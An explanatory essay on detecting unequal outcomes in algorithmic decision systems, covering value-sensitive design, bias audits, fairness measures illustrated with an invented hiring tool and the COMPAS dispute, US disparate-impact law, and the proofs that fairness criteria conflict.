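# Value-sensitive design and bias audits of AI systems: what they can and cannot detect about unequal outcomes

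## Unequal outcomes and the three proposed remedies

Employers, lenders, courts and welfare offices use software to score people, and the scores help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a visit from an inspector. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past records. The results often differ between women and men, or between ethnic groups. Designers, regulators and researchers have proposed three main remedies. In value-sensitive design, designers identify the people a technology affects and what they value, and turn those values into design requirements. Training on more diverse data means adding records from groups that the existing records cover poorly. A bias audit is a structured check of whether a system's decisions or errors differ between groups.

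### An invented hiring tool

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for jobs as warehouse supervisors, 600 from men and 400 from women. Software scores each application either 0.8, meaning an 80% chance that the applicant would do the job well, or 0.2, meaning a 20% chance. The company interviews the 300 men and 140 women who score 0.8 and rejects everyone else.

Sex, like race, is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. The company invited half of the men and 35% of the women. This gap is a disparity, which is a measured difference between groups in a decision, an error rate or a result, whatever its cause. A finer breakdown might reveal other disparities. Women aged 46 to 55, for example, are an intersectional group, meaning people who share two or more protected attributes. If the company invited four of 40 applicants in this group, comparing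 all women with all men would not reveal the group's 10% invitation rate.

Counting errors also requires knowing who would have done the job well. A real employer never learns this about the people it turns away, but an invented example can specify it.

| | Would do the job well | Would not do it well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men invited | 240 true positives | 60 false positives | 300 |
| Men turned away | 60 false negatives | 240 true negatives | 300 |
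| Women invited | 112 true positives | 28 false positives | 140 |
| Women turned away | 52 false negatives | 208 true negatives | 260 |

The base rate is the share of a group for which the predicted outcome is true. Here it is 50% for men (300 of 600) and 41% for women (164 of 400). The table doesn't show why the rates differ. The difference could come from unequal chances to gain experience or from how the company defines good work.

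### The measures

All the common measures of fairness are calculated from four counts within each group: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). In the formulas below, N is the size of the group.

| Measure | In words | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that receives the favourable decision | (TP + FP) / N | 50% | 35% |
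| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | rate of group / highest rate | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | Among people for whom the outcome is not true, the share wrongly flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 11.9% |
| False negative rate | Among people for whom the outcome is true, the share the system missed | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 31.7% |
| False discovery rate | Among people flagged, the share wrongly flagged | FP / (FP + TP) | 20% | 20% |
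| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were correct | (TP + TN) / N | 80% | 80% |

A tool's scores are calibrated if, among the people in each group who receive a given score, the outcome occurs as often as the score predicts. Formally, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g, where Y = 1 means that the person would do the job well. The invented tool's scores are calibrated. Among people who scored 0.8, 240 of the 300 men and 112 of the 140 women would do well, which is 80% of each. Among those who scored 0.2, 60 of the 300 men and 52 of the 260 women would do well, which is 20% of each.

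The vendor of this tool could truthfully report that it is equally accurate for both sexes, that its scores mean the same thing for both, and that an invitation is equally likely to be a mistake. A rejected applicant could also truthfully reply that the company turned away nearly a third of the suitable women but only a fifth of the suitable men. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) recount how journalists at ProPublica found more false alarms for black defendants and more missed reoffenders among white ones, while the developer replied that the program predicted about equally well for both. The conflict follows mathematically from the unequal base rates.

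COMPAS also shows that whether a false positive or a false negative does the harm depends on what the system flags people for. If COMPAS wrongly flags a defendant as dangerous, the defendant may lose his freedom. If the hiring tool wrongly flags an applicant as suitable, that applicant gains an interview, and the person harmed is the suitable applicant it missed.

Researchers have turned several of these measures into requirements. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two of them. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates (the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate). Simon and colleagues cite a count of over twenty notions of fairness in AI research.

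These measures differ in the records they need. An auditor can compute selection rates and impact ratios from the decisions and each applicant's sex, if the company has recorded it. The false discovery rate requires follow-up on the people invited. False positive and false negative rates require knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed, which nobody in hiring knows. The impact ratio is therefore the easiest to obtain, but it doesn't show whether anyone was suitable.

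### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, the usual threshold for the impact ratio is 0.8. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Under this four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The invented tool's ratio of 0.70 is below the threshold.

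This rule of thumb does not define discrimination, and agencies can find adverse impact in a smaller gap or discount a larger one that rests on a handful of people. It should not be treated as more than a rule of thumb, because the company could raise its ratio to 0.8 by inviting 20 of the 52 suitable women it had turned away, by inviting 20 of the 208 unsuitable ones, or by inviting 38 fewer men, which helps no woman. Ferrara objects more generally to audits that compare a single number with a fixed threshold, because random variation causes false alarms in small groups while real differences in large groups go undetected.

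### Disparity, discrimination and statistical bias

Discrimination is a disparity or treatment that is wrongful under a stated legal or moral standard. An auditor can measure a disparity, but to call it discrimination, the auditor also needs the standard and facts that the measurement does not contain.

Most discussions of hiring tools assume the standard set by US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still held the requirements unlawful because the Act also covers practices that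 are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact, unlike disparate treatment, in which the employer acts because of the person's race or sex.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) lays out the three steps that a disparate-impact case now has. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refuses an equally effective practice with a smaller disparate impact. In the debate on AI, a less discriminatory alternative means another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact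 Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude far more women than men and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it. For the invented tool, the ratio of 0.70 would help a plaintiff with the first step. It would not show whether the scores predict good work, or whether another model would predict it as well and invite more women.

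The weight the ratio deserves is now in legal dispute. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. In the Office's view, statistics may serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, but unequal effects alone are not enough, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates had outperformed the others. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results to avoid this disparity broke the ban on disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable.

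The statute has not changed. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that some states and cities are adding their own requirements, including bias audits of hiring tools. Federal agencies are nonetheless dropping the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed its references to them effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the Guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The four-fifths rule may therefore lose its official basis while auditors continue to use it. The two legal camps disagree far less about measurement than they seem to, since both want to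 know what caused a disparity and what purpose the practice serves, which an impact ratio does not show.

Discrimination can also occur where no disparity appears. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group for one feature and penalises it for another, so the effects cancel out in the totals. If the hiring tool marked women up for a degree and down for part-time work, it could invite equal shares of women and men and still judge individual women by different rules from men.

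Statistical bias is also distinct from disparity in outcomes. An estimate is statistically biased if its average differs from the true value. A bathroom scale that adds a kilogram to every reading is biased in this sense, but it treats everyone the same. The invented tool's scores have no statistical bias for either group, since they average 0.50 for men and 0.41 for women, exactly the two base rates, yet the tool still produces a disparity in invitations.

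### Where unequal outcomes come from

In an early analysis of bias in computer systems, published in 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the word in yet another sense. They called a system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. This excludes a random glitch that makes one applicant miss out on an interview, and a consistent error that harms no one unfairly. They distinguished three sources of bias, which Simon and colleagues restate.

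Pre-existing bias exists before anyone builds the system. It comes from society or from individuals who influence the design, usually without anyone intending it. The hiring tool would acquire it by learning from the ratings of past managers who marked women down. Technical bias arises from the limits of the tools and from attempts to put a number on something that is hard to quantify. A programmer who reduces "experience" to years of unbroken employment builds a penalty for parental leave into the tool, perhaps without considering applicants' sex. Emergent bias appears only in use, when knowledge or values change or when the actual users differ from those the designers expected. For example, the company might start using its warehouse tool for office jobs, where most applicants have careers unlike any in the training records. A related term is drift, a change over time in a system's population,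 data or use that alters its results.

Machine learning can also produce the same result in more specific ways. One is through the target label, the recorded quantity a model learns to predict, which may differ from what its users care about. The company wants good supervisors, for example, but its files contain only managers' ratings. Another is through a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for an unrecorded one, as surname and address do for race. If the company deleted the column for sex from its hiring data, career breaks and part-time work would remain, and a model could pick up much of the same information from them.

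An audit before release cannot find emergent bias that has not yet arisen. Better training data will not fix a crude definition of experience. Simon and colleagues report the criticism that research on fair machine learning has concentrated on pre-existing bias and neglected the other two sources, technical and emergent bias.

### What each remedy claims to do

Value-sensitive design is meant to help a team decide what to protect. It considers people who never use the technology but are affected by it, and tries to build their values into the product through conceptual, empirical and technical work. A team designing a hiring tool, for example, might consult applicants as well as the recruiters who use it, and decide that rejecting a suitable person matters more than wasting an hour on an unsuitable one. It would then make the false negative rate its main measure. None of the formulas can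 determine that choice. The method's weakness is that a team can choose well and still build a model that doesn't protect what it chose.

More diverse data changes what the model learns. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, makes the case for it in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), arguing that automated hiring tools rely on data that do not sufficiently reflect all workers and can therefore shut out qualified people on the basis of race, sex, ethnicity or disability. This is plausible, because a model trained on records of thousands of successful male supervisors and a few dozen female ones will have learnt the signs of success in men's careers, and more records of women could correct that. But if the managers' ratings in those records are themselves unfair, adding records will add more of the same unfairness.

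A bias audit compares a system's outcomes across groups on a measure the auditor chooses, using test cases before release or real decisions afterwards. Auditors can use this method on nearly any system because it requires no theory of how a disparity arose. They can therefore find a disparity without learning how to fix it, and a good result covers only the groups and measures they chose.

Researchers have gathered evidence on these claims in very different ways. Some have used paired-input tests, which submit cases identical except for a signal of group membership and compare the outputs. Each kind of evidence would reveal some disparities in the invented tool and miss others, roughly as follows.

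| Kind of evidence | What investigators would do with the hiring tool | A disparity they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design case study | Interview recruiters and applicants, and record what the designers changed | One that no participant had noticed |
| Proof or statistical analysis | Work out which measures can agree, and how many applicants a comparison needs | One that arises outside the assumptions |
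| Training experiment | Train the model with and without extra records of women, then compare | One that both versions share, for instance through a poor target label |
| Accuracy test | Run the tool on people whose job performance is on record | One among people absent from the test set |
| Paired-input test | Submit each application twice, under a man's name and a woman's | One that comes from career breaks, since both copies contain the same break |
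| Outcome records | Compare what happened to real applicants | One between groups the company never recorded |
| Published compliance audit | Read the figures that a law obliges the company to publish | One in any measure the law leaves out |
| Repeated monitoring | Recompute the same figures every few months | One in a measure nobody chose to track |

The city of Amsterdam supplies a different sort of evidence, because it brought the remedies together in one model for screening welfare applications.

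## Value-sensitive design: its procedure and the case studies of its use

Batya Friedman introduced the term value-sensitive design in the mid-1990s, and her laboratory at the University of Washington first applied the method mostly to information technology, such as web browsers and software for sharing knowledge at work. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics. In 2006 Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning published a list of 13 values that computer systems often affect. It includes privacy, autonomy, accountability and freedom from pre-existing, technical and emergent bias. Friedman and Hendry call the list incomplete and warn that any such list may favour the people whose concerns it includes.

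### The three investigations

A team can start with the conceptual, empirical or technical investigation, and should return to earlier ones when a later one reveals something new.

In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology will affect and what the values at stake mean. Direct stakeholders use the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected without using it. For a résumé screener, the recruiters are direct stakeholders. The indirect ones include the applicants it scores, the warehouse staff who will work under whoever gets the job, and people who stop applying because their friends never heard back. The founders' web page, *About VSD*, describes a toolkit of "stakeholder tokens" that helps designers look for people the project has excluded. This is difficult in hiring because a company can easily interview its own staff but rarely hears again from applicants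 it turned away.

Defining a value means breaking it into parts that someone could check. Friedman, Kahn and Borning divided informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. A browser that stores a tracking file without telling the user fails on disclosure, and one that shows an unreadable notice fails on comprehension. Friedman and two colleagues worked on this problem in the Mozilla browser.

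In the empirical investigation, teams use interviews, surveys, focus groups and prototype trials to find out how stakeholders experience the technology and which values matter most to them. Women returning from parental leave might tell the designers of the screener that the application form leaves no room to explain a gap in employment, a problem the recruiters had never noticed.

In the technical investigation, the team examines how existing technology supports or hinders the values, or designs technology that supports them better. The team might find that the model lowers an applicant's score for every year without a job, and build a version that ignores gaps in employment.

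Friedman and Hendry think design can favour some values over others, but rules, incentives and habits of use also shape what a technology does, so good features don't guarantee good results. For example, recruiters given a screener that only sorts applications might start rejecting the bottom half unread. A careful design study before release would not show the resulting disparity, so the team has to keep watching how people use the product.

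### When values conflict

Friedman and Hendry argue that changing how a technology supports one value usually affects others. In their example, records of political donations in the United States were always public, but anyone who wanted to see them had to travel to a government office, which partly protected donors' privacy. Putting the records online made politics more transparent and removed that protection. The screener raises a similar conflict, because the company can compare women with men only if it records each applicant's sex, which some applicants would rather not disclose.

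Consulting people may also reveal that they disagree. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024), in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, describe such a disagreement in health care, where patients may prefer AI systems that disregard race and sex, while clinicians may consider those attributes necessary for an accurate diagnosis.

Value dams and flows is one of the few structured procedures for such conflicts. Designers ask stakeholders about each proposed feature. They drop a feature that even a small number of people strongly oppose (a dam), and favour one that many people want (a flow). For instance, if a tenth of applicants strongly objected to automatic analysis of their recorded voice, the team would leave it out even if most applicants didn't mind. The result depends on whom the team asks and how strong an objection has to be to count.

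### From a value to a test

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, proposed a values hierarchy to connect abstract values with engineering. The hierarchy has a value at the top, norms below it for what people should do or achieve for the sake of that value, and design requirements at the bottom that make each norm specific enough to build. A team can then write a test for each requirement. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, call this a "top-down" process, running from intended ethical effects to technical specifications.

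The table applies the hierarchy to the invented hiring tool. The values and thresholds are also invented.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for qualified people | A suitable applicant's chance of an interview should not depend on sex | False negative rates for women and men differ by at most 5 percentage points | 31.7% and 20%: fails |
| Access to a trade that has excluded women | The company should invite women and men at similar rates | The impact ratio is at least 0.8 | 0.70: fails |
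| Recruiters' trust in the tool | An invitation should be equally reliable for women and men | False discovery rates differ by at most 5 percentage points | 20% and 20%: passes |
| Accountability | Rejected applicants should be able to get a reason and a human review | Staff answer every request within ten working days | Involves no comparison of groups |

The value a team chooses largely determines which disparity anyone later measures. A team that consulted only the recruiters might have chosen the third row of the table, run an honest test and released the tool, while one that started from accountability would have built an appeals desk and never compared women with men. The choice of value also determines which groups the test compares, and all three comparisons in the table would miss the low invitation rate of women aged 46 to 55.

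Each step down the hierarchy adds something not contained in the level above. The idea of opportunity, for example, does not imply a limit of 5 percentage points instead of 2 or 10. In a study of news recommendation, Engin Bozdag and van de Poel conceded that "usually more than one translation is possible". To guide the choice, Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk describe a "Fairness Tree" that selects a measure according to whether a decision punishes people, assists them or distributes something scarce. For scarce resources, the recommended measure is a comparison of each group's true positive rate, which amounts to the first row of the table. They add that such aids remain too technical unless stakeholders have a say in the selection.

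A team that adopts the first row's requirement at the start of design can plan to learn how rejected applicants would have performed, for example by giving a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants a trial period in the job. An auditor who arrives two years later cannot recover that information if nobody collected it.

Some values cannot be measured numerically. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) object that audits concentrate on harmful bias and neglect values that depend on context, such as people's ability to contest a decision. Their framework breaks each value into criteria and lets an assessor look for evidence in working practices and visible features of the system, as well as in measurements. For the last row of the table, an assessor might check whether the rejection letter tells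 applicants how to appeal.

### How completely teams carry out the method

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviews 219 papers published between 1996 and 2016. Only 17 described a technology that researchers had taken through all three investigations. In 106 papers the researchers applied none of the three, and in another 63 they only analysed the meaning of values. Of the 17 projects that included all three, four reported returning to an earlier investigation, and three described a specific or repeatable way of identifying stakeholders. Seven gave demographic data on participants. The other ten did not, so readers cannot tell whether anyone from the groups most at risk took part.

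*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied the method to AI. Researchers conducted all three investigations in 21 of them, but reported repeating any stage in only one. An earlier review by Anne Gerdes and Tove Frandsen had concluded that users of the method generally neglect the technical investigation. Cociancig and Heuer did not find this in AI research, but they found that researchers rarely explained how they turned values into requirements.

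The two reviews don't show a trend, because Winkler and Spiekermann examined only projects with all three investigations, while Cociancig and Heuer also accepted partial ones. Both reviews also depend on what researchers chose to report. A team that revised its design four times but described only the final version would count as never having revised it.

For unequal outcomes, which values the AI studies examined matters more than how complete the studies were. Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15, more often than any other value on the standard list. Researchers more often included freedom from bias because of the literature or their own views than because the people they consulted raised it. Only one study mentioned generative AI, so this research provides little evidence about résumé screeners that use language models.

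### Trials with engineers and the public

Several researchers have tested parts of the process separately. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studied datasheets, which are standard documents that explain why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains, how it was cleaned and what uses suit it. Boyd asked engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data for face recognition, and gave only some of them a datasheet. The engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily as they tried to understand the problem.

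This is better evidence than most in the field because it includes a comparison group, but it measures only what engineers noticed. Boyd distinguishes between recognising an issue, understanding its particulars and deciding what to do, and an engineer can do the first two and still train the same model. Readers can also learn from a datasheet only what it contains. A datasheet for the hiring records would show that they include only a few dozen female supervisors, but not that managers had marked women down, unless its author knew.

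Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, ran four online workshops with 17 early-career researchers, most of them master's students. The participants listed steps to make a fictional health chatbot responsible, using two sets of prompt cards in turn, one from Nokia and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The order of the sets varied. In total, participants produced 153 ideas with the 20 Nokia cards and 77 with the seven MIT cards, so the MIT set yielded more ideas per card. Sadek and colleagues did not test whether any of the ideas would have improved a chatbot.

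In another exercise in the same workshops, participants matched the 20 Nokia cards to the 13 values and agreed with the researchers on 17 cards. They matched the card on checking that training data are representative to freedom from bias. But they matched the card on reporting results for different groups, which describes the core of a bias audit, to trust. A team that looked up the cards for freedom from bias would therefore have missed that card. Participants also found it hard to act on the prompts. One answered the repeated question of whether they had considered something with "no, and I didn't have time to".

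Value-sensitive design relies on affected people noticing harms that engineers overlook. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, examined how well members of the public do this. They recruited 110 people through the research platform Prolific and showed each person up to three of 13 descriptions of public-sector AI systems used for tasks such as allocating housing or detecting immigration fraud. Participants rated the risk of a mistake and picked from a list the groups that the system might harm. The researchers compared these choices with their own list of vulnerable groups for each system.

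In 81.5% of responses, the participant named at least one group that the researchers expected. But on average, participants named 51.6% of the expected groups, and they named some groups much more often than others.

| Group the researchers expected participants to name | Share of cases in which participants named it |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity; national origin | At least 86% |
| Gender | 50% |
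| Age | 43% |
| Parental status | 29% |

The groups that participants missed most often are the ones at risk in the invented hiring tool, where career breaks and part-time work lower women's scores. If a consultation raises no concern about mothers or older applicants, that is weak evidence that they are safe. Asking more people helps. If each person has a 43% chance of thinking of age, and their oversights are unrelated, the chance that all five members of a panel miss it is about 6%. Real panels will do worse when their members tend to overlook the same things, as five childless 25-year-olds might. A list of single attributes also makes it hard to report a concern about an intersectional group. Someone worried about women aged 46 to 55 could only tick both gender and age, which looks the same as being worried about all women and all older people.

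The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers drew up the list of expected groups, so a "miss" may just be a disagreement with them. The participants had also studied sample answers by a fictional social worker, which could have steered them towards thinking about social inequality, and they had no personal stake in the systems. Still, their risk ratings rose slightly with the researchers' judgments of severity, by 0.14 points for each extra point on the researchers' five-point scale.

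A project on Wikipedia came closer to a working system. In 2018 Haiyi Zhu and colleagues described "value-sensitive algorithm design", which brings stakeholders' knowledge and feedback into the early stages of building an algorithm. They used it to develop a tool that helped groups of volunteer editors find new members. The project shows that people affected by an algorithm can influence how it works before it is finished. But it dealt with recruiting volunteers, and offers little guidance on disparities between protected groups in jobs or welfare.

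### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared the disparities in decisions made by a system designed with the method and by a similar system designed without it. Neither Winkler and Spiekermann nor Cociancig and Heuer report such a comparison in the work they reviewed. So there is no direct evidence on whether value-sensitive design reduces unequal outcomes.

To test whether value-sensitive design reduces unequal outcomes, researchers could give 20 teams the same hiring records and brief, randomly assign ten of them to use the method, and run all 20 finished models on the same test applications. If those ten teams' models had smaller gaps in false negative rates, that would be evidence that the method helped. If the gaps were no smaller, the researchers would need the teams' design notes to find out why. The teams might have overlooked the problem, or they might have identified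 it but lacked the data to fix it. Without a trial of this kind, a successful case study shows that a team noticed a concern and changed a design in response, but not how much the change helped.

### Is a theory of ethics missing?

Moral philosophers have long objected that the method does not specify which values should take priority. Recruiters may want speed, current staff may want colleagues like themselves, and rejected applicants may want their applications reconsidered. Interviews can reveal these preferences but cannot establish which deserve weight. Noëmi Manders-Huits, an early critic, warned that designers who draw moral conclusions directly from such findings confuse what people want with what is right.

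Friedman and Hendry reply that moral philosophy has not settled these disputes, so a design method should not treat them as settled, and designers can choose a theory for each project. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for instance, has used the ethics of care, and Mary Cummings has used just war theory. Friedman and Hendry add that the method already has moral content, because its duty to consider everyone affected gives indirect stakeholders moral standing. Evidence from AI projects gives this reply some support. Cociancig and Heuer found two studies that derived their values from an explicit theory, and concluded that the theory's only practical effect was to replace the standard list of values with another list and its priorities.

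That defence works better for researchers than for public bodies, which must justify their choices to people who disagree with them. Two teams could pick different rows of the table above, reach opposite verdicts on the same tool, and both truthfully say they followed the method. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) identify three limits on how far value-sensitive design can justify binding government decisions to deploy a system. Cociancig and Heuer suggest that researchers examine and document their own values before they begin, which would at least let outsiders see why a team chose its row.

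### Who can refuse a system?

A company can consult people without giving them a veto. For example, it can interview 50 applicants, record that most of them oppose automated screening, and install the screener anyway. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* treats power as something the method still needs to account for, and Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk argue that participation should empower the people affected as well as improve the data.

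Defenders can point out that the method already allows refusal. Friedman and Hendry say that a design team may conclude that it should build nothing or return to an older technology. They imagine a team that examines electronic voting machines with no reliable chain of custody and recommends going back to mechanical, paper-based ones. Value dams let even a small number of strong objections stop a feature.

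In both cases, however, the design team makes the decision or the recommendation, and it usually works for an organisation that wants the product. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients opposed the city's screening model, but the city piloted it anyway. Job applicants have even less influence, because no standing body represents them and they often don't know that software has scored them. An employer could address this by giving applicants' representatives a binding vote on release, but none of the three investigations requires one.

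## Proofs about fairness measures and flawed targets

Proofs from 2016 and 2017 show that, in most real settings, no design can equalise every fairness measure at once, so a team usually has to choose between the rows of its values table. Researchers developed these proofs while trying to settle the argument over COMPAS, the program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

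In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending in its analysis of 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
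|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that proved correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw bias in the second and third rows. Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the last row, where a flag is about equally reliable for both groups. This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica preferred calibration, and found that COMPAS had it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, distinguishes the two properties. Calibration concerns people with the same score, while predictive parity concerns everyone above a cutoff. A calibrated tool can lack predictive parity if, among the people it flags, one group mostly scores 5 or 6 and the other mostly scores 9 or 10.

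Some critics thought the score cutoff of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained at a cutoff of 7. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake with the cutoff for screening dates that left too many reoffenders in its data and raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the share of flags that proved correct, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its accusation.

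*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute in which an auditing program confirmed both sides' claims. Each side had specified fairness differently, so better data would not have ended the dispute.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two claims are linked by arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the share of true cases that the tool flags, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are correct, which is one minus the false discovery rate. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

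(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

and therefore

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are identical for both, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 30% and 50%. A tool finds 60% of the true cases in each group, and 75% of its flags in each are correct. In group A, it correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 60 of the 700 who are not true cases, a false positive rate of 8.6%. In group B, it correctly flags 300 and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who are not true cases, a rate of 20%. At this level of performance, the designer can equalize the false positive rates only by making the groups unequal on another measure.

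| What the designer equalises | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (75%) and TPR (60%) | False positive rate | 8.6% | 20% |
| TPR (60%) and false positive rate (20%) | PPV | 56% | 75% |
| PPV (75%) and false positive rate (8.6%) | TPR | 60% | 26% |

Chouldechova calculated that giving black defendants the same false positive rate and positive predictive value (PPV) as white defendants would raise the share of black reoffenders missed from 28% to about 70%. She thought unequal PPVs might be better in at least some cases.

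Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.
- People for whom it is not true also have the same average score in both groups.

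All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

To see why, suppose that in both groups the true cases have an average score of x and everyone else has an average score of y. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). For group A, with a base rate of 0.3, this means 0.7y = 0.3(1 − x). For group B, with a base rate of 0.5, it means y = 1 − x. Both equations hold only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction. The invented hiring tool is calibrated but imperfect, and its groups have unequal base rates, so it must fail at least one of the other conditions. It fails both, since suitable men average 0.68 and suitable women 0.61, while unsuitable men average 0.32 and unsuitable women 0.27.

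The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including a judge's intuition. Replacing the software with people would not avoid the conflict.

Equal selection rates also conflict with the other criteria. If a tool has the same error rates in both groups and does better than a lottery, it must select a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that no two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together when base rates differ, and extends the question to every finite checklist of criteria.

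### What the proofs leave open

Narrowing one gap can leave another unchanged or narrow it too. Suppose the company improves its hiring tool so that the scores become 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and they remain calibrated for both sexes. An invitation is still equally reliable for women and men, but the gap in false negative rates shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 5, and the gap in false positive rates from 8 to 3.

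*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives a formula for this effect when scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. The formula adds three weighted gaps between groups: the difference in average scores among true cases, the same difference among everyone else, and the difference in miscalibration. Their total equals the tool's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the true cases and its share of the rest. In the hiring example, men make up 65% of suitable applicants and 56% of unsuitable ones. That difference stays fixed, so cutting the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.09 reduces the total by 44%. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only redistribute the total among the three gaps, and one that lowers accuracy increases it. However, large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the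 total.

Designers may also accept small differences. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found many ways to keep false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs each within 5 percentage points across groups when base rates differ by less than 20 points. Even groups A and B, whose base rates differ by exactly 20 points, can meet this standard. If a tool finds 60% of true cases in both groups and has false positive rates of 5% in A and 10% in B, its PPVs are 84% and 86%. But an innocent person in group B is still twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A, which is easy to miss when the tolerance is set in percentage points.

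Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three limits. They often found one, but they found none for a Ukrainian-language exam with base rates of 4.3% for female and 10.7% for male students. Their search program had access to the true outcomes, so a successful search shows that a fair selection exists, but not whether a model could learn to make it. Dividing people into intersectional groups makes the task harder, because the largest difference in base rates between groups can only stay the same or grow.

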